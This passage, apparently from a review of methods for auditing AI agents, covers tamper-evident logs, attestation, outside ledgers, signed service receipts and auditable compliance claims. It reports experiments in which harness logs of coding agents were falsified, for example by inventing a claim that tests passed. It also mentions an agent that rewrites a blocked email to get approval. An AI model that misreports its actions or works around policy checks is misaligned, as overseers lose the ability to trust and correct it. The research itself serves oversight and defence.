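*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. It calls the recorders "witnesses", but they see the actions, unlike the witnesses that only store head hashes. Each recorder numbers the entries in its channel consecutively, chains them and continuously publishes roots to a transparency log.

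If the tool channel contains entries 17, 18 and 20, entry 19 is missing, because the recorder must have assigned that number. Software can detect the gap as soon as entry 20 arrives. If the missing entry is the latest one, software can't detect the gap until another entry follows, which is the truncation problem again.

A hash chain already exposes the removal of an entry that was chained and anchored. Sequence numbers can also reveal an entry that the harness lost before chaining the rest. If the harness lost entry 2 of the boiler session this way, and the recorder had numbered the actions as it observed them, the remaining entries would be numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5.

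An action that never passes through the channel gets no number, so the entries before and after it would be numbered 18 and 19, with no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore call their completeness proofs "channel-relative" and say that a deployment must list its unrecorded channels before anyone can claim completeness. A recorder at the tool channel would still count the clean-up script as one call.

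Their remedy is a *readiness profile*, which the operator seals and publishes before the agent starts. It lists the channels that have recorders and the known channels that do not. If the association's profile had listed file deletions as unrecorded, an investigator would know that the lack of deletion entries was not evidence that no files had been deleted. If it had listed them as recorded, the missing entries would need an explanation. The profile cannot list a channel that the association did not know about.

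Numbering also works only if the recorder is honest, since a dishonest one could leave out an action and number the rest without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat such a recorder from within one organisation, and that at best, records kept by other organisations will contradict it. They describe *HANSARD* as an architecture, not a system, and leave open whether recording at all five points would be practical at production scale.

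### What trusted hardware adds

A verifier who relies on completeness by construction needs evidence that the right recorder was running. Trusted hardware can provide some of that evidence. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A trusted platform module is a separate security component that records how the machine started and how it is configured. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes the two as complementary.

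In remote attestation, the hardware signs a digest of the program it has loaded. If the association had published the recorder's code, a verifier could compute that code's digest and compare it with the signed one. The attestation should also refer to the session, for example by including the digest of the genesis, so that the association cannot present an attestation from another day.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that a verifier must currently trust that the operator did not switch the recording off. With an attested gateway, the verifier could instead check that the gateway ran a known, unmodified build. *HANSARD* would also keep the recorders' signing keys in trusted hardware, so that an agent could not use them to sign a false entry.

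Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. The published recorder might have a bug, or its specification of which actions to log might leave out deletions. Attestation also doesn't prove that every action reached the recorder, because an isolated recorder can log only the requests that the rest of the machine passes to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues name two further risks, a stolen attestation key and a channel outside the attested boundary.

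Much of this is still only planned. Bindschaedler and colleagues list the attested gateway as future work, and Keita and Homan describe hardware-backed attestation as the next step for K-Veritas. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists binding log entries to attested hardware as an open gap. The reasons it gives include that language models need a lot of memory and produce output piece by piece. Building an attested recorder at the tool boundary is a smaller task, because the model can run outside the attested hardware.

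Hardware helps most when the recorder also holds the agent's credentials, as in *Agent Authenticator*. If the mail server accepts the repairs assistant's emails only with a credential stored inside the attested recorder, the recorder is close to being an independent writer in Zhao's sense. An email could then go unlogged only through a flaw in the recorder, the hardware or the mail server. For actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file, the verifier still has to trust whoever set up the machine.

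## Testing the log against a record someone else wrote

If no action can bypass the recorder, every designated action gets an entry, but the entry can still be false. The chain and the seal on the boiler session would pass verification in each of the following cases.

| How the entry becomes false | Example | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a result | The repairs assistant writes that it checked the engineer's calendar, though it never did, and the harness logs the message word for word | The calendar's access log |
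| The harness misreports a result | The mail server rejects the email, and the harness logs an acceptance | The mail server's log |
| A tool returns false data | The repairs database lists a visit that no engineer made, and the harness logs the search result accurately | The engineer's job sheet, or the tenant's own account |
| The harness names the wrong agent | One sub-agent searches the database, and the harness logs the search under another | The database's login records, if each agent has its own login |

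The entries for the calendar check and the repair visit accurately record that the model wrote the message and the database returned the result. They mislead only a reader who takes them as evidence that the agent checked the calendar or that an engineer came. A log format that labels model text separately from tool results makes the first mistake less likely, but only another source can show whether the engineer came.

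A sealed entry is useful even if it's false, because the seal commits the association to it. Suppose entry 4 records that the mail server accepted the email at 14:02, but the mail provider's log shows a rejection. The association could change an ordinary log to match the provider's. With a sealed log, it has to explain the contradiction, though this doesn't show whether the association lied or its software made a mistake.

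Keita and Homan look for contradictions of this kind in research results. K-Veritas records processor and memory use, so a claim of training a model on a large dataset would look suspicious if the graphics processor had been idle. But the researcher's own machine supplies both the results and the hardware readings, and a second record is most useful when the party that wrote the log cannot also write that record.

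### An audit of sixteen frameworks

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the courtroom term in their title to describe a log backed only by its writer's word. They examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no append-only log. The other three had one that the framework wrote, and one of those added a checksum that the framework also computed.

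Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework in three separate passes and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated this, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and also found no framework with an independently checkable record. Two people checked a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the 80% the researchers required in advance. Nobody checked the finding about outside records in the same way, although anyone can look up the quoted lines. That finding is consistent with the survey by Nian and colleagues.

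Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never made, that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which is expected of a hash chain, but the experiment confirms it in real software.

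Logs also lose content without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing: 21 because the reply contained multiple calls, 14 because of rejected arguments, and two for unknown reasons.

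SWE-agent refused those 35 calls, so they had no effect, and a designation limited to executed actions would not require entries for them. They would still matter to an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. If the repairs assistant had asked to send the tenant's phone number to a contractor and the harness had refused, the association would want to know about the attempt.

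Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them. The logs looked complete and orderly, so a reader would have had no reason to pick out those 33.

### How often readers notice a false log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could make up for the lack of an outside record. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which produced 140 logs. A script then made altered copies of 115 of them, removing, rewriting or fabricating one message or tool result in each copy. Three models and twenty people judged the originals and the altered copies, without seeing both versions of the same log together.

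| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's higher detection rate would be little help to an auditor with many logs. If 5 logs in 100 were false, Gemini would flag about four of them along with about 40 honest ones. Claude would flag only about five honest logs but miss about half the false ones. With 115 pairs, the detection rates could be off by up to about nine percentage points, so the gap between Claude and the human readers is less certain than it appears in the table.

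These figures are for fairly careful tampering. The researchers repaired their script over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked correctly 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to notice.

Asking a model directly whether a log was faithful helped it catch some falsehoods. Claude called all 14 of the aider logs with the invented test claim unfaithful, compared with 5 of 13 honest ones. But it flagged only 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, so it could not reliably tell those from honest logs. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 logs with the invented claim, but it also flagged 11 of 14 honest ones. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented claim as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

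The same readers could usually work out what was wrong with the code when they had the log. Claude named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%. A log can therefore help an investigator find a fault even if the investigator cannot check the log.

The models also overestimated the support for their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, but 69% qualified under a mechanical rule that traced each passage to its writer. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Five people checked 100 of the rule's labels and agreed with 82.

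Even the lower figures are too high, because the rule counts tool output that the harness itself logged. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written. An auditor who uses a language model to review logs should use ordinary software to trace each quotation to its writer, rather than rely on the model's assessment of its evidence.

### Comparing a log with a ledger in both directions

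Dai and colleagues propose a second record as a remedy, which they call a ledger. A process outside the harness writes it at two boundaries that the harness has to cross to do anything useful.

- At the model boundary, a proxy stores every request the harness sends to the model and every reply.
- At the environment boundary, other software records every program that starts, every file that changes, and each program's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the program succeeded.

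The ledger has its own hash chain and a public timestamp. To compare it with the log, software splits both into units, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool result. If *L* is the set of units in the ledger and *R* the set in the log, then

*L* \ *R* = the units in the ledger but not in the log, which the harness left out, and

*R* \ *L* = the units in the log but not in the ledger, which the harness invented or rewrote.

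If the repairs assistant's model asked for a database search and the harness left the request out of its log, the request would be in *L* but not in *R*. If the harness added a sentence in which the assistant claimed to have phoned the tenant, that sentence would be in *R* but not in *L*. If the harness rewrote a search result, the result should appear in both differences, with the original text only in the ledger and the new text only in the log.

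The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in aider's logs that the hash chain had accepted. It found 98 of the 115 altered copies from the first set of runs, which the researchers had used to develop the rules. Of the 17 it missed, 15 were in SWE-agent's logs, where the researchers had looked only for omissions.

The later tests are more informative because an auditor would have to use rules written before the disputed log existed. In those tests, the software read each log without access to an unaltered original.

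| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 as the model, three formats | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 as the model, two further formats | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model or receiving it from there. Most of the 37 false alarms came from the last tool result of a run. The harness logs that result, but the run ends before the result goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted such results in one format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs, so the lower figure of 1 in 115 comes partly from fitting the rules to the data.

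The runs with GPT-5.5 are a fairer test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The software reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs from the first three formats, but these were tool calls that really were missing from SWE-agent's logs. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and the software flagged all of them.

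The figure of 52 out of 56 depends on a later correction. The scoring script, which the researchers had finalized in advance, could not properly read one format's exported database and found only three of that format's eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the script found all eight. Without that correction, the total would be 47.

Each exemption can also let a falsehood go unnoticed. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison missed two alterations, one of which changed a failed test to a passed one in the last tool result. In the boiler session, the confirmation that the draft is gone could be altered in the same way if the session ended before the model received it. Dai and colleagues also had a model that knew the rules try to get invented entries past the comparison, and they fixed the one weakness it found.

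### The provider's copy

The ledger protects against a dishonest harness only if whoever runs the ledger is honest. If the housing association ran it, the association could falsify both the ledger and the log. The tenant would then have two matching records, both from the party she distrusts.

The model's provider may have its own copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. Comparing the logs with these copies instead of the ledger gave the same findings on all 84 runs.

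This worked less well when the researchers added the other two formats. The provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, or 73%, though every copy it returned matched. The researchers had collected the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas a tenant's complaint might not reach an auditor for weeks. An auditor would need to know how long the provider keeps its copies, and should get them directly from the provider, not through the association. If an association runs a model on its own computers, there is no outside provider to supply copies.

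The provider's copy also covers only the model boundary. A harness could give the model the same false result that it writes in the log, and the provider would store that false result too. The researchers tested this by changing failed tests into passes before the result reached either the model or the log. Exit codes recorded at the environment boundary exposed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed, and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

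But an exit code carries little information. If the association's harness falsely reported to both the model and the log that the database search had found no earlier visits, the search program would still have finished successfully. The ledger would therefore contain the false result with a normal exit code, and the comparison would show no discrepancy. Exposing the false result would require a record from the database.

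The ledger's overhead is modest. It has to store about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, but the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call.

The study covers only five harnesses, fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy to the model. This stopped it from bypassing the ledger, but it also prevented those agents from sending email or using outside services. The study gives good evidence that the comparison can expose false logs of short coding sessions, but it did not test how well a ledger would cover the repairs assistant's email.

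### Receipts signed by the called service

An email leaves the operator's machine, so the mail service can better record what it received. *Notarized Agents* proposes that services sign receipts for the calls they receive from agents. Its protocol, Sello, is for owners who distrust the company that runs their agent. If a software company ran the housing association's repairs assistant, the email to the tenant would produce a receipt as follows.

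1. The agent calls the mail service and presents an authorisation token. This is a signed permission that also contains the association's public encryption key.
2. The mail service checks the signature on the token, then sends the email or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt containing the type of action, digests of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or met with a refusal.
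4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the association can read it, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own key.
5. It submits the receipt to a transparency log, which returns a Merkle proof that the receipt is there.

To collect its receipts, the association computes a digest of the token and searches the log for everything filed under that digest. It checks each receipt's Merkle proof and the mail service's signature, then decrypts the contents. Neither the agent nor the software company has the mail service's key, so neither can forge a receipt.

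The association still has to trust the mail service to describe the call truthfully and protect its key, and the token's issuer to put the right encryption key in the token. It also has to trust a registry to state correctly which signing key belongs to which service, and the transparency log to return the receipts it holds. The association must keep its own decryption key safe, because nobody can read the old receipts without it. *Notarized Agents* assumes in its security analysis that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

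If someone steals the mail service's key, Sello uses the transparency log's clock to limit the damage. A thief can put any time inside a forged receipt but can't choose when the log accepts it. The association therefore rejects receipts that the log accepted at or after the key's revocation time in the registry. Forged receipts that the log accepted between the theft and that time would still pass.

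The cryptography takes little time and storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the email's length, because it contains only digests. At the measured speed for batches, checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds.

These measurements used a simulated log on the same laptop, so they leave out the delay in reaching a real one. A service could avoid making the agent wait by submitting the receipt in the background. But if the service crashed between sending the email and submitting the receipt, the email would have no receipt.

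A verifier can compare a receipt with the agent's log only if the harness and the mail service followed the same serialisation rules. If the harness used a salted commitment, the verifier also needs the secret value.

### False, missing and withheld receipts

A mail service that colludes with the software company can sign a false receipt, and the association can't detect this from the receipt alone. *Notarized Agents* suggests checking the receipt against records from other services involved in the same action, but says this extra defence has no cryptographic guarantee. For the boiler email, the only other outside record might be the one held by the tenant's mail provider.

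A dishonest service could also sign a second receipt for an event that happened only once. Sello therefore treats receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action and digests and fall within the same second. But an agent that retries too quickly can send the same email twice within a second, and the association would then count two real emails as one.

An agent can avoid receipts by not calling any service that issues them. To the association, an agent that deleted local files or used a non-participating mail service would look the same as one that did nothing. *Notarized Agents* sketches a partial remedy in which chosen services send regular messages whether or not the agent calls them, so that missing messages would be suspicious. Nobody has built this, and the operator might be able to block those messages too.

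Receipts that exist can also fail to reach the association. A Merkle proof shows that one receipt is in the transparency log, but it does not show that the log returned every matching receipt. If the log held twenty receipts for the token and returned ten, all ten would pass every check. This can happen in three ways:

- The log's operator withholds some receipts.
- The search index is incomplete. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index every field in a receipt's header and may not support searches by token digest.
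- The association searches one log when some of its receipts are in another.

The most thorough remedy is to download the whole log and search it locally, which defeats withholding but takes a lot of bandwidth and storage. A log could instead sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given size of the log. If an omitted receipt later turned up, the association would have evidence against the log. Services could also submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that it would stay hidden only if all of them withheld it. Sello's first version includes none of these safeguards, so it helps owners find receipts but does not prove that they have found them all.

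The most immediate obstacle is that no services issue Sello receipts as of 2026, according to *Notarized Agents*. The paper says services have no reason to take part, but suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make payment conditional on them, or customers might pay more for services that provide them. For now, an auditor is more likely to get an ordinary server log from the mail provider. That log can still contradict the association's account, but the auditor has to trust the provider's storage and ask for the log before the provider deletes it.

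### Choosing between the two records

The ledger and the receipts are both written outside the harness, but they cover different actions and depend on different people.

| | Ledger at the agent's boundaries | Receipts from called services |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed | Calls to services that issue receipts |
| Who must cooperate | The operator, and the model provider if the verifier wants an outside copy | Each service, the transparency log and the registry of keys |
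| Main gaps | What a remote service did, and false results that reach both the model and the log | Local actions, calls to other services and receipts that the log does not return |
| Evidence so far | Tests on short coding sessions | Speed tests with a simulated log |

In the boiler session, the ledger would cover the writing and deletion of the draft, and the complaint and search results that the model received. A receipt would help most with the email, if an outside company ran the mail service. A receipt from the repairs database would add little if the association ran that database, because the association would then hold the key that signed the receipt.

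The unlogged email to the heating contractor shows why an association might want both. If the agent sent it through the mail service, the service's receipt would have no matching entry in the log. If the agent used a program on the association's machine to contact some other service, there might be no receipt, but an accurate ledger would still record that the program had started.

Neither record would show that no engineer made the repair visit. The ledger would contain the search result as the database returned it, and the database's receipt would contain a digest of the same false text. Receipts also can't distinguish two sub-agents that use the same token.

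The tenant has a further problem if the association runs the agent itself, because the association is then both owner and operator, and only it can decrypt the receipts. An auditor with the token's digest could still count the receipts and see which services signed them, because Sello leaves those details unencrypted. That might show that the mail service had signed two receipts when the log had one email. To learn what the second email contained, the auditor would need the association's help. *Notarized Agents* suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well, but this has not been implemented.

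### PeerReview and the treatment of missing evidence

Researchers worked on this problem well before language-model agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computers that belong to different organisations and may not trust one another. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of what it sends and receives. Other computers can request the log, replay it with a reference copy of the program, and compare the results with the messages the first computer sent.

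In one of the paper's examples, a server has 10 units of storage to allocate. It grants 5 units to one client and 8 to another before the first has released any. Each client receives an answer that looks correct, and they can discover that the server has promised 13 units only by combining their evidence.

Replay is hard to apply to agents, because PeerReview requires a correct node to be deterministic, and a model is not. Dai and colleagues, who cite PeerReview among the sources for their design, compare two accounts of the same run instead of running the agent again. A verifier could also replay only the harness's code, using the model's recorded replies as inputs, if that code were deterministic.

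Haeberlen and colleagues identify limits that still apply. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale, and its messages alone would not reveal the mistake. Exposing it would take a nearby station or a satellite image, just as exposing the false repair visit would take the engineer's job sheet. A node can also hide another's misconduct by withholding the messages it received, as a colluding mail service could. If the system must detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limited PeerReview to systems of a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows much larger systems.

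PeerReview also treats proof of misconduct differently from missing evidence. A node *exposes* another only when it can prove misconduct. If a node fails to acknowledge a message, the others *suspect* it, because the network may have delayed the message. They withdraw the suspicion if the acknowledgement arrives.

Comparing an agent's log with a set of receipts calls for the same caution. A call the agent reports may lack a receipt because the service doesn't issue them, because it crashed before submitting one, or because the transparency log failed to return it. *Notarized Agents*, which proposes this comparison as future work, says that a missing receipt means either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. That conclusion is too strong, but a missing receipt does justify suspicion and a request to the service for its own records.

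A valid receipt with no matching log entry is stronger evidence. It shows that whoever holds the service's key signed a statement that someone called the service with the agent's token. The service might be lying, or someone else might have used the token, but the association would have to explain why its log contains no such call.

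## Deciding which claims a log supports

Whether an email with no log entry counts against an operator depends on what the operator claimed. Operators tend to state their claims in one plain sentence, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao uses that sentence in a hypothetical case about a firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to people. The sentence doesn't define approval or specify whether someone who approves ten emails at once has approved each of them, so two auditors could read the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

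### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and a decision rule that turns the records into a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. In the firm's case, an authorisation server issues each permission as a signed *grant*, and the rewritten claim looks like this:

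| Element | What the firm's claim fixes |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment to an outside address needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
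| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One email without a grant contradicts the claim. To support it, a complete delivery log must show every email, and each must have a grant. |

The new claim is narrower than the old sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, covers one month and one version of the policy, and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. If the new claim passes, the firm has evidence only for that claim and should not return to advertising the broad one.

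The auditor and the firm need to agree on all this before anyone opens a log. Otherwise the firm could find an email that appears to break the policy and then decide that the policy never covered it, or that the period ended the day before. An auditor who wanted to find fault could likewise stretch the policy or the period to include an email.

Zhao adapts this step from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. The standard requires practitioners to check, before they accept a job, that suitable criteria exist and that they can get the evidence. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails this check because it specifies no policy, period or record.

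### Three verdicts

The verdicts for a claim that every action complied with a policy are as follows.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
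- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, nobody can check a rule about recipients using entries that omit the recipient.

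### The email case

Zhao invented five sets of records to show how the verdict changes with the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings only | The claim about March is undecidable |
| B | Three matching records of an email, tx-19 | This email complied |
| C | An email, tx-23, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant in a complete grant log | This email violated P-7, so the claim about March is contradicted |
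| D | An email, tx-31, with no grant named, and a gap in the grant log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A validly signed agent log with three emails, and a delivery log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the settings include an approval step but let the agent write to any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. An auditor could reasonably object to that permission, but the settings show only what the agent was able to do. They don't record what it sent in March.

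State B is an example of good evidence. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorisation server logged that the user alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for one recipient and one attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computed the attachment's digest itself, and the result matched the digest in the grant. Together, these records settle whether tx-19 was approved, but not whether any other email was.

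Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation under alvarez's account, but no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved a grant for this email, and it contains no grant that covers it.

The agent's log entry for tx-31 has no reference to a grant and no identifier linking the email to the other records. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may have been in the lost log, so an auditor cannot conclude that tx-31 was another violation. Zhao tells auditors to report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

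That only partly solves the problem, because an operator who expects a bad verdict would prefer to lose the log. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. A customer could settle this in advance with a contract term that treats an email with no surviving grant as a breach. The finding would still be "undecidable", but the operator would no longer gain from it.

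In State E, described earlier, a person may have sent the extra email from the agent's account. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could probably have told whether the agent or a person sent the email.

Zhao treats the gateway and the authorisation server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. This works for an auditor within the firm who suspects only the team behind the agent. A client who distrusts the whole firm would see all three records as coming from one party, and would want at least one from outside the firm, such as from the recipient's mail provider.

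Nobody has tested whether auditors reach better verdicts this way. Zhao suggests planting known violations in complete records, then deleting fields or whole records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### One violation and every email

Suppose the gateway logged 200 emails in March. If one had no grant, the claim is false, because the firm said "every". If all 200 had grants, the claim could still be false, because another email may have bypassed the gateway.

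The logic is that of any universal statement. Let S be the set of emails in scope, and let G(x) mean that a valid grant covers email x. The claim is

G(x) for every x in S,

and a single x in S without G(x) refutes it. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to know that the list of emails contains all of S, which no inspection of the listed emails can show. This is why the firm needs evidence that every external email must pass through the gateway, for example that its network blocks all other routes.

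Zhao proves the first half using the same assumptions as Lemma 1. If the records show an email in scope, the agent sent that email in every history that fits the records. If a complete grant log contains no grant for the email, then no grant existed, so the claim is false in all of those histories and "contradicted" is the right verdict.

Contradicting a claim still takes two reliable pieces of evidence. For tx-23, the gateway's record shows that the email left the firm, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. Even if nobody would trust an agent's log as proof of good conduct, it can be useful here, because its writer had no reason to admit to an email the agent never sent. The missing grant counts as evidence only because the grant log is complete. If the firm had lost an hour of that log in which alvarez could have approved tx-23, the verdict would be "undecidable".

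The auditor would need a different rule if the firm had said that at least 95% of its emails had grants. One exception among 200 would not disprove that claim, so the auditor would need to count the exceptions.

### Confirmation and authorisation

The chat window recorded that someone using alvarez's account had confirmed tx-23. That record does not count as approval under P-7 because of who wrote it and what it covers, although many people would call it approval and alvarez may well have wanted to send the email.

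The agent's own interface logged the confirmation. If the agent or its team can write to that log, they can add a confirmation that nobody gave. Zhao uses Lemma 1 to prove that when only the audited party records an approval, no sound rule can support a claim that a person approved every action. The authorisation server is outside the agent's control, so its record can help support such a claim.

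A grant also has to specify the details that matter, which for P-7 are the recipient and the attachment's digest. If the grant only allowed the agent to "send email", the firm could show that somebody had given permission, but not that they had approved sending this document to the press.

AIMS, the IETF working-group draft on agent identity, makes the same distinction. Zhao quotes its statement that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires them to be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. AIMS lets each organisation decide which actions need a person's approval, so the requirement for a grant behind every external email comes from the firm's policy.

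Even a perfect grant doesn't show that alvarez read the document. Zhao warns that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes, and suggests having a person approve a limited batch through the authorisation server instead. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on whether people read batches more carefully, and someone approving forty documents at once may well skim them.

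An auditor should also look at what came before the approval. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent did its work normally or found a way around the policy.

### Common claims and the evidence they need

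People make seven kinds of claim about what an agent's log shows.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| This entry is unchanged | The entry, its links or Merkle proof, and a seal or head hash that the operator cannot replace | Whether the entry was true, and any changes before the seal or anchor |
| This came before that | In a sealed chain, an entry for the first action's result that precedes the entry for the second action's start | The order of actions that overlapped, and of effects that a queue delayed |
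| This agent did it | A credential that only this agent can use, and a record from the service that accepted it | Whether someone else's hidden instructions misled the agent |
| Nothing is missing | A record that the agent's side does not write and that every relevant action must reach, compared with the log in both directions | Actions by a route that bypassed both records |
| The content is true | An account of the same fact from someone who observed it and whom the log's writer does not control | Facts that nobody else recorded, and errors that both accounts share |
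| The action was authorised | A grant that a person approved beforehand, that covers the action's details, and that was valid when the agent acted | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The action was safe or intended | None for the claim as worded, though an auditor can check a specific rule in its place | Intentions, and harm that no rule anticipated |

Evidence for one claim rarely supports another. A seal on the boiler session would show that nobody has changed the entry for the email to the tenant, but not that the mail server accepted the email. The mail provider's record could show that the server accepted it, but not that anyone at the housing association had approved it. Every claim still depends on the records being unaltered, because an auditor can't rely on a grant log or a gateway log that someone may have edited.

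Operators often combine two of these claims and overstate one, as in "our logs are complete and tamper-proof". Zhao tests the two claims separately. An auditor first checks the signatures and chain against a checkpoint that another party holds, then checks completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Even a log that passes both tests is not tamper-proof, because the operator can still destroy it.

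The last claim needs rewriting before anyone can check it. An auditor can't determine from the log whether the repairs assistant meant to disclose the tenant's phone number or whether its reply was safe, but can check whether any email went to an address outside an approved list. To check a rule such as "the email discloses no identifying information", someone has to read the email and judge whether it complies, because no field in the log contains the answer.

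Some operators support a safety claim with a test score instead, and that score needs the same scrutiny. Zhao examines CatchBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers that tests methods for spotting agents with more privileges than their tasks need. The benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One method scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The method's score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources, so its overall score is a poor guide to how it would do on a new agent.

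### What *AIVS* claims

Publishers of log formats make some of these claims on behalf of anyone who adopts their formats. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, a single-file format containing a session's log, a signature, a public key and a program that checks them. Despite its name, it is an individual's Internet-Draft that expires in March 2027.

Stone writes in the summary that any recipient can verify that "every action in the session is accounted for and unmodified". Both parts of this claim are too strong. Stone later explains completeness as the absence of insertions and deletions in the chain. A log that is complete in this sense has not been changed since the harness wrote it, but it could still be missing an email that the harness never logged.

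"Unmodified" is also wrong for the inputs, outputs and error messages, which an auditor would care about most. Each entry's digest leaves them out, covering the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous digest. If the housing association used this format, it could change the logged recipient and text of its email, or change the logged search results to show no repair visits instead of two, and every digest would still match.

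Stone states this exclusion openly and explains that it lets operators shorten outputs and remove secrets without breaking the chain. The commitments described earlier would serve the same purpose while still protecting the text. The draft also tells developers to store the source of any script the agent runs in a browser, and calls this cryptographic proof of what ran. But the digest omits the source, along with other inputs, so an operator could replace both the script and the digest stored beside it.

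The instructions for checking the signature also omit a step. The verifier recomputes each row's digest, then checks the signature on a session digest taken from the signature file, but never recomputes the session digest from the rows to compare the two. Someone who followed only these instructions would accept a rewritten log accompanied by the original signature. A better verification program could easily add the comparison, but the party under audit supplies both the program in the bundle and the public key.

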